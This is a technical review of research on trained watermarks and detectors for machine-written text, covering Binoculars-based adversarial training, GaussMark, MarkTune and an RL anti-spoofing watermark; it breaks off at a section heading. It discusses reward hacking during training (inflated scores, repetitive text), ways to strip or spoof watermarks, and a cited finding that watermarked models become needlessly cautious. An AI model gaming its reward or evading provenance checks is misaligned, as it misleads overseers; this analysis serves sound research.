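The denominator of the Binoculars score can shift without any training. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that instruction prompts move the scores of machine text towards the human range, and that two-model detectors get worse because the cross-entropy between the models shrinks.

Changing the observer makes sense when the only aim is a better detector. Fu, Guo and Li (2025), in *DetectAnyLLM*, trained a scoring model on a fixed collection of human and machine texts. Their statistic, d, measures, in standard deviations, how much more probable a text is than slightly altered versions of it. The reward is −|γ − d| for a machine text, where γ is a target they choose, and −|d| for a human text. Training therefore pulls d towards γ for machine texts and towards 0 for human texts. The reward for a machine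 text falls if d rises past γ, so the objective does not push d ever higher.

Fu and colleagues also removed the KL penalty that an earlier method had used to keep the scoring model close to its original state. They argued that a detector doesn't need to remain a good language model. The resulting detector had an average AUC of 0.935 on one part of their benchmark. The texts never changed, so all of the improvement over the untrained scoring model came from the detector. A watermark, by contrast, has to change what the writing model produces.

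### Training the writer and the detector together

Elhassan and colleagues attached two low-rank adapters to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. With one adapter the model becomes the performer, which writes the text, and with the other it becomes the observer, which helps detect that text.

They framed the training as a min-max problem, in which the program pushes the score down on one kind of text and up on another while trying to keep the performer a good language model. One of the losses they describe is

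L_P(s) − λB(s) + B(s_gen)

Here s is a reference text, s_gen is a text the performer generated, and L_P is the performer's cross-entropy. The program minimises the total, which lowers the score of generated text, raises the score of reference text, and keeps the performer good at predicting the reference text. The weight λ sets how much the reference text's score counts.

This loss has no minimum because B(s) can rise without limit, so training can always lower it further, however badly the performer predicts ordinary text. Elhassan and colleagues report that the problem was hard to optimise because robustness, naturalness and performance on ordinary tasks conflicted with one another.

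They also tried the opposite signs:

L_P(s) + λB(s) − B(s_gen)

This version raises the score of generated text and lowers the score of reference text, which reverses the original detector's convention. Statements about the method conflict in the same way, so it is unclear whether a marked text should score high or low. Either could work in principle, since training changes both models, but one direction has to be chosen because a detector that looks for high scores will miss a watermark that produces low ones. The choice also affects the risk of over-optimisation, because the score cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit.

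To limit over-optimisation of the score, Elhassan and colleagues restated the problem as a constrained one and enforced the constraint with a penalty. They compared an exponential penalty with a quadratic one that applies only beyond the limit. Neither is a strict barrier, as the name "regularized barrier" partly suggests.

A finite penalty does little to limit a score with no maximum. Suppose the limit applies to cross-entropy and the penalty has a weight of 0.01. Exceeding the limit by 5 nats per token, which would ruin a language model, adds a penalty of about 1.5 in the exponential form and 0.25 in the quadratic form. Both are much smaller than the 19.2 points of score gained in the example above by shrinking the denominator from 2.5 to 0.1.

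The penalty may not apply to the easiest way of raising the score, which is to change the observer. All the losses that Elhassan and colleagues list as alternatives include the performer's cross-entropy, but none includes the observer's. If the constrained version is built in the same way, it won't prevent the observer from becoming a terrible language model. In the two-word example, the score rose from 1 to 12.4 while the performer didn't change, so a limit on the performer's loss would have had no effect.

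In one variant, the program trains the two models on separate objectives. The performer minimises L_P(s) − λB(s), where s is the reference text, and the observer minimises B(s_gen), where s_gen is the generated text. Because the performer is trained only on the reference text, any change in what it writes is a side effect. It is hard to see why this would leave a strong signal in the generated text.

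### The reference text

The reference text came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that is almost entirely machine-written, although Elhassan and colleagues treat it as human-written. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) built it by having two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant, and they state in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* that it involves no human queries. Some of the opening messages include passages from web pages, about 10,000 passages in all, but ChatGPT wrote the accompanying instructions and the replies.

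In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) filtered the 1.47 million dialogues down to about 200,000. They had found that a model trained on the full collection began its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They removed such replies and corrected the capitalisation, but the remaining dialogues still came from GPT-3.5.

The training therefore contrasted Llama's text with ChatGPT's, not with human text. Hans and colleagues designed Binoculars to give ChatGPT's text low scores, so the original detector should classify both models' text as machine-written. A detector could learn to tell the two models' styles apart and still be unable to tell Llama's text from a newspaper article.

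### What happened to detection

In the main detection test, the untrained pair of models had an AUC of 0.950. Elhassan and colleagues then trained with different penalties and values of λ, and repeated most of the runs with smaller adapters.

| λ | Exponential | Quadratic | Exponential, small adapters | Quadratic, small adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.968 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| 0.001 | – | 0.914 | – | – |
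| 0.01 | 0.968 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.930 |
| 0.1 | 0.868 | – | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.900 | 0.845 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.860 |

The best result, 0.968, is a modest improvement. At λ = 0.1 and above, detection was worse after training than before. With small adapters, the quadratic penalty made detection worse at every value tested.

The quadratic results show no steady trend. The AUC falls from 0.966 at λ = 0.00001 to 0.914 at 0.001, then rises to 0.954 at 0.01. Large variation between runs would explain this more simply than a complicated effect of λ. The AUCs come without error margins, and a difference of 0.04 between neighbouring settings makes it hard to put much weight on a gain of 0.018.

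Elhassan and colleagues conclude that exponential barriers outperform quadratic penalties because they make optimisation more stable. The exponential barrier does better by 0.014 at λ = 0.01, but the two are practically equal at 0.00001, and the quadratic penalty does better by almost 0.04 at 0.5 and 1.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee good detection at a low false positive rate, as Hans and colleagues warned when they introduced Binoculars. One of the model pairs they tested had an AUC of 0.997 but caught only 0.3% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. A detector with an AUC of 0.968 could also perform poorly at low false positive rates.

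### What happened to the model

Elhassan and colleagues also ran standard tests on the model they had trained with the exponential penalty at λ = 0.01. They compared it with the original model and with one they had fine-tuned without a watermark.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned, no watermark | Watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 65.0% | 64.4% | 68.1% |
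| TruthfulQA (multiple choice, second version) | 50.3% | 49.5% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 58.8% | 58.8% | 59.1% |
| LAMBADA accuracy (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.40 |

The watermarked model did as well as the original or better on most tests. Elhassan and colleagues take the gains as evidence that watermarking improves structured reasoning. They report gains of 8.0% on GSM8K and 4.7% on MMLU, but the first figure is a difference in percentage points and the second is a relative increase. In percentage points, MMLU rose by 3.1.

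The two fine-tuned models differ by 7.5 points on GSM8K, which is about four standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the gap. It would be surprising if a hidden signal in word choice improved a model's arithmetic. The gap might instead come from some other difference in training, such as how strongly each run changed the model. A second training run with a different random seed would help to show whether the gain is real.

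The watermarked model got worse on LAMBADA, the test closest to plain language modelling. Its perplexity rose by about 8%, or 0.076 nats per predicted word. This small loss suggests that this run didn't damage the model badly.

These tests measure whether the model picks the right answer or predicts the next word of someone else's text, and don't evaluate the model's own writing. A model could pass them and still produce repetitive prose, or a few junk outputs, for the reasons given in the previous section. To support a claim about over-optimisation, Elhassan and colleagues would also need to measure repetition in the generated texts and have an independent model or human readers judge them.

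### Whether the barrier made the difference

If the barrier prevents over-optimisation, training should over-optimise the score without it and not with it. The detection results include a pair of models before training and several pairs trained with a barrier, but no pair trained on the score without one, so the good runs might have been just as good without the barrier.

Changing λ could partly make up for the missing run, but the meaning of the results depends on what λ does in the constrained loss, and Elhassan and colleagues don't say.

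Suppose λ multiplies the watermark score, as it does in the two losses above. At λ = 0.00001 the score would have almost no effect on the loss, and the models would receive little more than ordinary fine-tuning. The best detection would then come from models that had barely trained on the watermark, and training on it more heavily would have made detection worse. Elhassan and colleagues seem to interpret λ this way, because they describe the runs at λ = 0.1 as aggressive and blame excessive watermarking for the results.

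If λ instead multiplies the penalty, a value of 0.00001 almost removes the barrier, because an exponential penalty with that weight reaches 1 only when the loss is 11.5 units over the limit. In that case, models with almost no barrier did as well as any and stronger barriers made detection worse, which would count against the claim.

The results would fit the claim if a smaller λ made the penalty rise more suddenly, much as a larger t does in a log barrier. Elhassan and colleagues don't describe λ this way, though.

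The rise from 0.950 to 0.968 may also have a more ordinary explanation, which is that training made the observer and the performer differ. A new adapter normally does not change the model's predictions before training, so if Elhassan and colleagues started theirs in the usual way, the two models initially made identical predictions. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars works less well with two identical models than with a base model and its instruction-tuned version. They then fine-tuned one of two identical models on an ordinary set of instructions and tested the detector after 1, 10, 50, 100 and 500 steps. Detection improved almost steadily on the same texts.

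Elhassan and colleagues fine-tuned on instruction dialogues too, so they might have got the same improvement without a watermark. They could have checked this with their model fine-tuned without a watermark, but they report its results for GSM8K and the other standard tests and not for detection.

### Wikipedia and news text

Elhassan and colleagues also ran the detectors on texts from Wikipedia and CC-News, a collection of news articles. For each detector they report the threshold that gives a chosen low false positive rate, and the share of marked texts that pass it.

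| Model | Threshold, Wikipedia | Marked texts caught | Threshold, CC-News | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.00% | 1.56 | 0.02% |
| Exponential, λ = 0.00001 | 4.15 | 0.08% | 3.10 | 0.10% |
| Quadratic, λ = 0.00001 | 4.05 | 0.04% | 3.19 | 0.08% |
| Exponential, λ = 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.00% | 0.48 | 0.00% |
| Exponential, λ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.00% | 0.62 | 0.00% |

No detector caught more than one marked text in a thousand, and a looser threshold would not have helped. Elhassan and colleagues tried different thresholds and report each detector's best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are marked) and recall (the share of marked texts that the detector flags). These scores all lie between 0.6666 and 0.6669.

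A detector that flags every text gets the same result. If half the texts are marked, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

On these two collections, then, no threshold was meaningfully better than calling everything marked.

Elhassan and colleagues present these figures as further support for their method, and they take the highest threshold, 4.15 for the exponential penalty at λ = 0.00001, as a sign of better detectability. But a threshold chosen for its false positive rate depends only on the scores of unmarked texts. A rise from 0.70 to 4.15 means that at least some unmarked texts also score higher. In Hans and colleagues' tests, even random tokens averaged only 1.35, so a score above 4 for an ordinary Wikipedia article suggests that training changed the models that compute the ratio, as in the two-word example.

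If so, these runs show the failure that the barrier was meant to prevent. The score rose severalfold on unmarked text, while detection remained close to zero. The inflation appeared at λ = 0.00001 but not at 0.01 or 0.1, which is consistent with λ multiplying the penalty, so that a tiny weight left the score almost unrestrained. This would be some evidence that a larger penalty weight limits inflation, but not that the penalty helps detection, because the more restrained models detected nothing on these collections. Five rows of results are thin evidence for either conclusion.

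The failure before training also needs an explanation. In Hans and colleagues' own tests on CC-News, Binoculars separated human articles from machine-written continuations very well. Those tests used different models, but that alone seems unlikely to reduce a good detector to chance accuracy.

The evaluation may have used the wrong sign. If machine texts score low and the program flags high scores, it will flag human texts first. It will then catch almost no machine texts at a strict threshold, and it will reach its best F1 by flagging every text. Elhassan and colleagues report exactly these results, and their uncertainty about which texts should score high makes such a mistake more plausible. The texts might also have been too short or otherwise unsuitable. If there was a sign error, the detectors could be better than they look, but the figures would still not support the method.

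No later version or published reply appears to have resolved these questions. A useful first step would be to score the trained performer's text with the original, untrained pair of models. Any improvement would have to come from the text, because the detector would be unchanged. Training only the observer would measure how much a better detector contributes by itself. A run without the barrier penalty is also necessary to show whether there was any over-optimisation to prevent.

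## A watermark test used as a reinforcement learning reward

All the Binoculars experiments used a penalty, so they don't show whether it had any effect. The MarkTune experiments include a run without one, as well as runs that vary the penalty's weight, its anchor (the reference from which it measures departure), the starting model and the reward. Zhao and colleagues found that training on a watermark test without a penalty raised detection slightly and made the text clearly worse. Adding a small penalty on the model's loss on human text removed most of the damage, but the same penalty failed when training started from an unmarked model.

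### GaussMark

MarkTune builds on *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025), an earlier watermark that needs no training. *GaussMark* adds random noise, ξ, to a single weight matrix of a model, and this noise is the secret watermark key. The entries of ξ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The marked model then writes text in the ordinary way. The developer must also keep the original weights private, because anyone who had them could subtract them from the marked weights to get the key.

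The detector computes

ψ(y) = ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩ / (σ‖g(y)‖)

Here y is the text, and g(y) is the gradient of its log-probability under the original, unmarked model with respect to the weights in the chosen matrix. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the log-probability would change if the matching weight increased. The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries in the noise and the gradient. ‖g(y)‖ is the length of the gradient.

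For small noise, ⟨ξ, g(y)⟩ is roughly how much the noise raised the text's log-probability. The marked model tends to write text that the noise made more likely, so this inner product tends to be positive for its output. Classical theory favours the exact log-likelihood ratio, but Block and colleagues could not easily work out a threshold for it. Dividing the approximation by σ and by the gradient's length gives a statistic whose distribution on unmarked text they know exactly.

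### Why training leaves the false positive rate alone

Take a text whose writer does not know the key. Its gradient is then a fixed list of numbers that has nothing to do with ξ. Dividing the gradient by its length gives a list u whose squares add up to 1, and the statistic becomes

ψ = u₁(ξ₁/σ) + u₂(ξ₂/σ) + …

Each ξᵢ/σ is a standard normal number. A weighted sum of independent standard normals is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1. With two weights and u = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. So ψ is standard normal whatever the text is, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. This result requires no assumptions about human language. Repetition distorts the green-list z-score, but here it changes only u and not the distribution of ψ.

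The argument also doesn't depend on the model that writes the marked texts, so it still holds after Zhao and colleagues train that model. It would not hold for a method such as *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), which trains the network that sorts tokens into green and red and so changes the detector too.

The guarantee holds only on average over random draws of the key, but a developer uses one key for many texts. If the gradients of some kind of text all pointed in similar directions, an unlucky key could flag that kind of text too often. As a partial check, Zhao and colleagues tested text marked with one key against ten other keys. The false positive rates ranged from 0.8% to 1.4%, about what chance would produce with 500 texts. A similar check on large collections of human text would be more informative.

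A marked text scores higher when more weights carry noise. Both groups illustrate this with a toy model in which a text is a list of d numbers, each equal to one weight plus random variation with variance 1. For marked text, the statistic is then about σ√d / √(1 + σ²). With σ = 0.05, the noise is too small to notice in any single number, but with d = 10,000 the statistic is about 5.

The score cannot exceed ‖ξ‖/σ, which is about √d. MarkTune adds noise to at least ten million weights, so this limit is above 3,000. Judging by the p-values that Zhao and colleagues report, their median watermarked text scores about 4.7. The limit is therefore too high to restrain training.

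### The trade-off that MarkTune tries to improve

More noise makes GaussMark easier to detect but also damages the text. Zhao and colleagues measure σ relative to the typical size of the weights, so at σ = 1 the noise is as large as the weights. On Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, the detector caught 78.8% of marked texts at σ = 1.0 with 1% false positives, and perplexity rose from 4.92 to 5.16. At σ = 1.6, detection reached 97.0% and perplexity 5.79. Still larger noise eventually makes detection worse, as Block and colleagues found, because the gradient describes the model's behaviour only close to the original weights.

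MarkTune starts from a GaussMark model with less noise than GaussMark normally uses (σ = 0.6 for Qwen3-4B-Base) and trains it to score higher. The objective is

E[ψ(y)] − λL

The first term is the average score of texts the model writes. The second is the fixed-weight penalty described earlier, with weight λ. L is usually the model's cross-entropy on human text.

One step of training goes as follows:

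1. The program draws 64 passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, to use as prompts.
2. The current model writes eight continuations of each, up to 256 tokens long.
3. The detector computes ψ for every continuation, using the original model for the gradient.
4. GRPO compares each score with the others in its group of eight.
5. The program makes three updates based on these comparisons. It clips the objective so that a continuation brings no further gain once its probability has changed by more than a set proportion.
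6. Each update also includes the penalty, computed on human passages from OpenWebText.

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so multiplying every ψ by ten would leave the updates unchanged. This makes a fixed λ less fragile here than in the earlier example, where a tenfold score moved the stopping point tenfold. But the division also keeps the reward from weakening when the scores in a group are close together. Even if the eight scores differ by only a few hundredths, GRPO rescales those differences to a standard deviation of one.

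Training Qwen3-4B-Base took 200 steps and about eight hours on four H200 processors. Training Llama2-7B took 300 steps and about 13.5 hours. Besides the penalty, Zhao and colleagues use early stopping to control the strength of the watermark. They varied the length of training from 50 steps to 500 or 600 to trace how detection trades off against perplexity.

### A first-order gain for a second-order cost

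Zhao and colleagues explain mathematically why the score can rise a lot while the text gets only slightly worse. Let θ* be the weights that predict human text best, and let δ be a small change to them. The average score changes by about s·δ, where s is its gradient. The cross-entropy rises by about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the model's predictions change with its weights. Cross-entropy has no term proportional to δ because θ* is its minimum, where its gradient is zero.

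Maximising s·δ − (λ/2)δᵀFδ gives δ = F⁻¹s/λ. Writing C for sᵀF⁻¹s, the result is

score gain ≈ C/λ

rise in cross-entropy ≈ C/(2λ²)

If C = 1 and λ = 10, the score gains 0.1 and cross-entropy rises by 0.005. Doubling λ halves the gain in score and cuts the rise in cross-entropy to a quarter. The earlier example, with a score of x and a loss of x²/2, has the same relationship between score and loss.

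The derivation replaces the network with a linear-softmax model, in which a text's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features minus a normalising term. It also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the human distribution, that training begins near that setting, and that F is invertible in the directions that matter. The approximation becomes exact only as λ grows without limit, but the actual runs used a λ of 0.01 or 0.005. The theory doesn't establish whether that is large enough, which depends on the units of the reward and the loss. Noise at 60% of the size of the weights is also not obviously a small change.

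The average score can also rise without improving detection. Suppose half the marked texts score 1 and half score 4. If training lifts the second half to 6, the average rises from 2.5 to 3.5, but the detector catches the same half as before. Zhao and colleagues point out this gap and close it by assuming that training shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards without changing its shape.

They also prove a detection result for a KL-divergence penalty with the trained model's distribution first. In the linear-softmax model, the ideal solution is the anchor model with ξ/λ added to its weights, so perfect training would apply GaussMark to the anchor. Their lower bound on detection assumes that the log-probability of every text curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. They call this an idealisation, and it can't hold everywhere in a linear-softmax model with finitely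 many possible texts, because a text's log-probability falls at most linearly with the distance moved, not quadratically. The theorem is therefore best read as intuition about the roles of λ and d.

For the linear-softmax model, s = Fξ, so the best change δ in the local result is again ξ/λ, which is GaussMark noise added to θ*. If this analysis were complete, MarkTune could beat GaussMark only by starting from a better model than the base model.

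### Detection and quality

The main test used 200-token continuations of 500 prompts from news articles. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-8B or Llama2-13B, computed the perplexity.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base: detected | Perplexity | Llama2-7B: detected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 1.0% | 4.92 | 1.0% | 6.55 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 96.4% | 5.51 | 88.6% | 7.09 |
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 | 71.2% | 6.78 |
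| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 | 98.2% | 6.75 |

The gain in detection over GaussMark is far larger than sampling error, which is at most about two percentage points. The gain in perplexity, the difference between 5.16 and 5.04, is only slightly larger than its standard error because perplexity varies so much from text to text. MarkTune also did better on answers to long-form questions, detecting 94.2% against GaussMark's 73.4% with Qwen3-4B-Base and 93.0% against 62.2% with Llama2-7B. When Zhao and colleagues tightened the false positive rate to one in 10,000 on the Qwen3-4B-Base news texts, MarkTune detected 80.0% and GaussMark 48.4%.

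They also measured the rate of duplicate three-token sequences, to track repetition, and computed a score called MAUVE, which compares a collection of model texts with a collection of human ones, here the real continuations of the same articles. A language model turns each text into a vector, the program sorts the vectors into clusters, and the score reflects how similarly the two collections are spread over the clusters. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

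### Changing the weight of the penalty

The most direct evidence on over-optimisation comes from repeating the Qwen3-4B-Base run with different penalties on human-text cross-entropy.

| Penalty weight λ | Detected | Perplexity | Repetition | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.2% | 5.88 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 0.005 | 97.6% | 5.35 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 96.4% | 5.04 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 90.2% | 4.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
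| Unmarked model, for comparison | 1.0% | 4.92 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

Without a penalty, the model over-optimised the score. Reducing λ from 0.05 to 0.01 raised detection by 6.2 points and increased perplexity by an amount too small to distinguish from noise. Removing the penalty raised detection by only another 2.8 points, but raised perplexity by 0.84, about nine standard errors. The damage to the text was growing while detection levelled off, as it does when a green-list watermark gets stronger.

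The damage was moderate, though. A perplexity of 5.88 is lower than the 6.65 that Zhao and colleagues measured for a green-list watermark with δ = 2, a common setting. The unpenalised model did not start producing gibberish, perhaps because it trained for only 200 steps with a low learning rate. The table can't show how much worse the text would have become in a longer run.

The error margins cover variation between texts but not between training runs, so a small difference between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. But the trend in detection and perplexity is steady across all four weights, whereas the quadratic penalty in the Binoculars work gave erratic results.

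### Choosing the anchor

Developers who train models on human preferences usually penalise distance from the model they started with. Zhao and colleagues argue that this penalty works against a watermarking reward, because a watermark has to move the model away from the original. They recommend anchoring the model to human text or a stronger model instead.

To test this, they replaced the cross-entropy penalty with the KL divergence from the base model. They picked two checkpoints, one to match MarkTune's quality and one to match its detection. In other runs, they used the KL divergence from Qwen3-8B.

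| Penalty | Detected | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaussMark, no training | 78.8% | 5.16 | 0.98 |
| KL to base model, quality matched | 79.6% | 5.09 | 0.98 |
| KL to base model, detection matched | 94.0% | 5.46 | 0.94 |
| KL to Qwen3-8B, λ = 0.01 | 85.4% | 5.13 | 0.97 |
| KL to Qwen3-8B, λ = 0.005 | 93.0% | 5.36 | 0.95 |
| KL to Qwen3-8B, λ = 0.001 | 98.6% | 5.69 | 0.93 |
| Human-text cross-entropy, λ = 0.01 | 96.4% | 5.04 | 0.97 |

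At matched quality, training with the base model as the anchor gave no measurable improvement over GaussMark. The theory predicts this, because the ideal solution is the anchor plus scaled noise, which is GaussMark when the anchor is the base model.

However, the comparison with human text changes both the anchor and the direction of the divergence, because cross-entropy on human text puts the human distribution first. The runs with Qwen3-8B change only the anchor, and they improve only a little on the base-model runs. Detection rises from 79.6% to 85.4% at a perplexity of about 5.1, and perplexity falls from 5.46 to 5.36 at about 93% or 94% detection. Most of MarkTune's advantage appears only with cross-entropy on human text, even though Qwen3-8B also computed the perplexity, which should have favoured the runs anchored to it.

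Training on the human text did not improve the model's writing either. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the clean base model on it with cross-entropy alone, perplexity rose from 4.92 to 4.97 and the other measures barely changed. By these measures the anchor was no better than the base model, so the linear-softmax theory would predict about the same trade-off as GaussMark. The measured trade-off was much better, so the cause must be something the theory leaves out.

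One possible explanation is that other layers could learn to compensate for the harm done by the noise, which a linear model cannot represent. In an early abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe the method as adapting the weights that carry no noise to maintain quality. But a penalty on distance from the base model should encourage such compensation too, and it brought no gain. The two penalties also differ in which text they are computed on and probably in how noisy their gradients are. A run with the human-first divergence from the base model, computed on the same passages, would help to separate these explanations.

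### Starting from a clean model

MarkTune's initial noise matters as much as the penalty. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 200 steps of GRPO from the unmarked model, with the same key and reward. They then fine-tuned each resulting model on ordinary text, training only a small set of added weights, to see how well the watermark lasted.

| Starting model and penalty weight | Detected | Perplexity | Repetition | MAUVE | Detected after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning |
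|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With noise, λ = 0.01 | 96.4% | 5.04 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 73.0% |
| Clean, λ = 0.01 | 95.2% | 6.21 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 49.6% |
| Clean, λ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 5.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 38.4% |

The clean run at λ = 0.01 is the example of reward hacking given earlier. Its text was worse on all three measures than the text from the unpenalised run that began with noise. Making the penalty ten times larger restored the quality but lowered detection by 14 points.

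The first two rows use the same objective but differ because 200 steps are too few to reach its best solution, so the result depends on the starting point. A penalty weight that works from one starting point may therefore fail from another.

The formula for ψ suggests why a clean model might learn to repeat itself. The clean model's texts have no systematic alignment with the key, but a few phrases align with it by chance. If the gradient of such a phrase is much the same each time, repeating it scales the numerator and denominator of ψ equally, so the score doesn't change. Adding an equal amount of unrelated text instead would typically divide the score by √2, so repetition is an easy way to preserve a high score that arose by chance. A model that already contains the noise produces varied text that aligns slightly with the key throughout, and training can strengthen that alignment. This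 mechanism is a conjecture, but measuring ψ before and after removing the repeated phrases would test it.

### Removing and replacing the reward

The reward could be unnecessary if heavy noise followed by ordinary fine-tuning gave the same result. Zhao and colleagues added noise at σ = 1.6 and then trained on human text alone. After 200 steps, detection had fallen from 97.0% to 88.8% and perplexity from 5.79 to 5.66. After 1,000 steps, they were 72.6% and 5.37. Cross-entropy training gradually undoes the damage from the noise, and the watermark is lost before the quality recovers. This run began with much more noise than MarkTune does, so it doesn't perfectly isolate the reward's effect, but it does rule out the simplest alternative to using a reward.

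The model trained on the green-list z-score reached 90.6% detection at a perplexity of 5.09, while an ordinary green-list watermark with δ = 0.8 reached 86.1% at 5.14. Repetition rose from 0.04 in the unmarked model to 0.06 in the trained model, the highest value in that comparison. The listed settings include a δ of 0.6, which suggests that the sampling code still favoured green tokens. If so, training raised detection to 90.6% from the 51.3% that δ = 0.6 achieves alone, but part of the watermark would disappear when a user samples without the watermarking code.

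### What perplexity, repetition and MAUVE can miss

Each measure misses some flaws that another partly captures. Gumbel-max, a watermark that OpenAI researchers developed, uses the secret key to choose tokens during sampling. In the news test, its texts had a perplexity of 4.89, slightly better than unmarked text, but a repetition rate of 0.18 and a MAUVE of 0.74. It would have ranked first on perplexity alone. Similarly, as MarkTune's outputs grew from 50 tokens to 500, perplexity improved from 6.50 to 3.75, while repetition worsened from 0.01 to 0.08.

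Averages can also hide lapses in single texts. One published MarkTune sample, about shares in a Dubai property company, predicts a "rally towards Dh5.20 in the next couple of months" in two consecutive sentences. Yet its perplexity is 4.63, lower than the 5.03 of the unmarked text for the same prompt.

These measures can help detect some of the rare junk that human-text loss can miss. If 1% of MarkTune's texts had a perplexity of 100, the standard deviation of perplexity across texts would be above 9. It was 1.37, compared with 1.34 for the unmarked model. Repetitive junk is harder to rule out, because it can have a low perplexity. If 1% of the texts consisted entirely of repetition, the average repetition rate would rise by only about 0.01, which is no more than the rounding in the reported figures.

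None of the three measures tests whether a text is true, follows instructions or works. This matters most for text with a right answer, such as code, because one badly chosen token can break a program that otherwise looks normal. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite existing text with a watermark. The results were good for books, but most methods did poorly on code. Watermarks can also change how a model behaves. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that marked models often become too cautious or too permissive. The three measures can miss this, since a needless refusal can be fluent, varied and typical of human prose.

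### Other tasks and attempts to remove the mark

For these reasons, Zhao and colleagues also gave the watermarked models standard tests. Scores on the MMLU exam questions hardly changed. On school mathematics and a programming test, MarkTune came first or second among three watermarks stored in the weights. It did much better than GaussMark on programming, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of noise. Block and colleagues had found almost no loss from GaussMark on their tests of mathematics and language understanding, but they used different models and settings.

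After a program moderately paraphrased the Qwen3-4B-Base texts, the detector still caught 85.2% of those watermarked with MarkTune, compared with 43.8% for GaussMark. It caught 85.8% of the MarkTune texts after translation into French and back. Heavier paraphrasing reduced detection to 25.4%, and deleting half the words, which also ruined the text, reduced it to 6.8%.

Changes to the model weakened the watermark without removing it. Storing the weights at lower precision cut detection from 96.4% to 75.4%, and merging the model with another cut it to 58.4%. The watermark also passed to an unmarked Llama2-7B that Zhao and colleagues trained to imitate a MarkTune version of the same model. The detector flagged 91.6% of the imitator's texts, compared with 98.2% for the MarkTune version. They did not test a smaller imitator or full retraining of the marked model.

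## Watermarks whose detector is trained as well

MarkTune trains only the writing model and keeps its detector fixed. If the detector is trained too, the objective can rise because the detector has started to respond to something other than the watermark. The trained observer in the Binoculars method was vulnerable to this problem, but those experiments did not isolate it. Other researchers have found that their detectors respond to unwatermarked texts and models.

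### A network that chooses the green tokens and also scores texts

In a spoofing attack, someone uses a company's watermark to make its model appear responsible for changes it didn't make. The attacker can take a marked text and change its praise to criticism or insert hate speech, but leave most of the green tokens in place, so the detector still attributes the text to the model. To resist spoofing, a watermark would have to survive a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but disappear when the meaning changes.

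In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, first released in October 2025, Li An and colleagues tried to train a watermark that would survive paraphrasing but disappear if someone inserted hate speech. Their network reads a whole text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of being green. A language model then rewrites the text, favouring the green tokens. To check a text, the detector runs the same network on it to get a green list, then calculates the share of the text's tokens on that list. A paraphrase should produce nearly the same list, so the watermark remains detectable. Inserting hate speech should change the list enough that the text no longer has an unusually high share of green tokens.

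GRPO trains only the network, not the language model. For each original text, the program samples eight green lists and has the language model write a marked version with each. It then makes three edited copies of each marked version: a paraphrase, a copy with the opposite sentiment, and a copy with two to five short hateful sentences inserted. It edits the unmarked original in the same three ways, and the network scores all the texts.

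The score D is the average probability, over the tokens of a text, that the token is green. With m for the marked text and u for the unmarked original, the reward is

R = D(m) + D(m, paraphrased) − D(m, sentiment changed) − D(m, hate speech added)
− |D(u) − 0.5| − |D(u, paraphrased) − 0.5| − |D(u, sentiment changed) − 0.5| − |D(u, hate speech added) − 0.5|

D(m) rewards detection, and the paraphrase term next to it rewards a mark that survives rewording. The two terms with minus signs reward the network when a spoofing edit removes the mark. The term |D(u) − 0.5| penalises scores for unmarked text that differ from 0.5. This keeps unmarked text in the middle of the scale, so that marked text can score above it and spoofed text below it. The last three terms apply the same penalty to edited copies of the unmarked text, and An and colleagues added them to stop reward hacking.

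The published formula for D doesn't match this description. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities, as does the version in the March 2026 conference proceedings. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so this score could not equal 0.5, and the anchor terms would push unmarked text towards the highest possible score, at which every token is certain to be green. The formula is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text refers to an average probability and the conference version also includes tests of anchors from 0.3 to 0.7, which make sense only for probabilities.

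### How the network can earn the reward without a watermark

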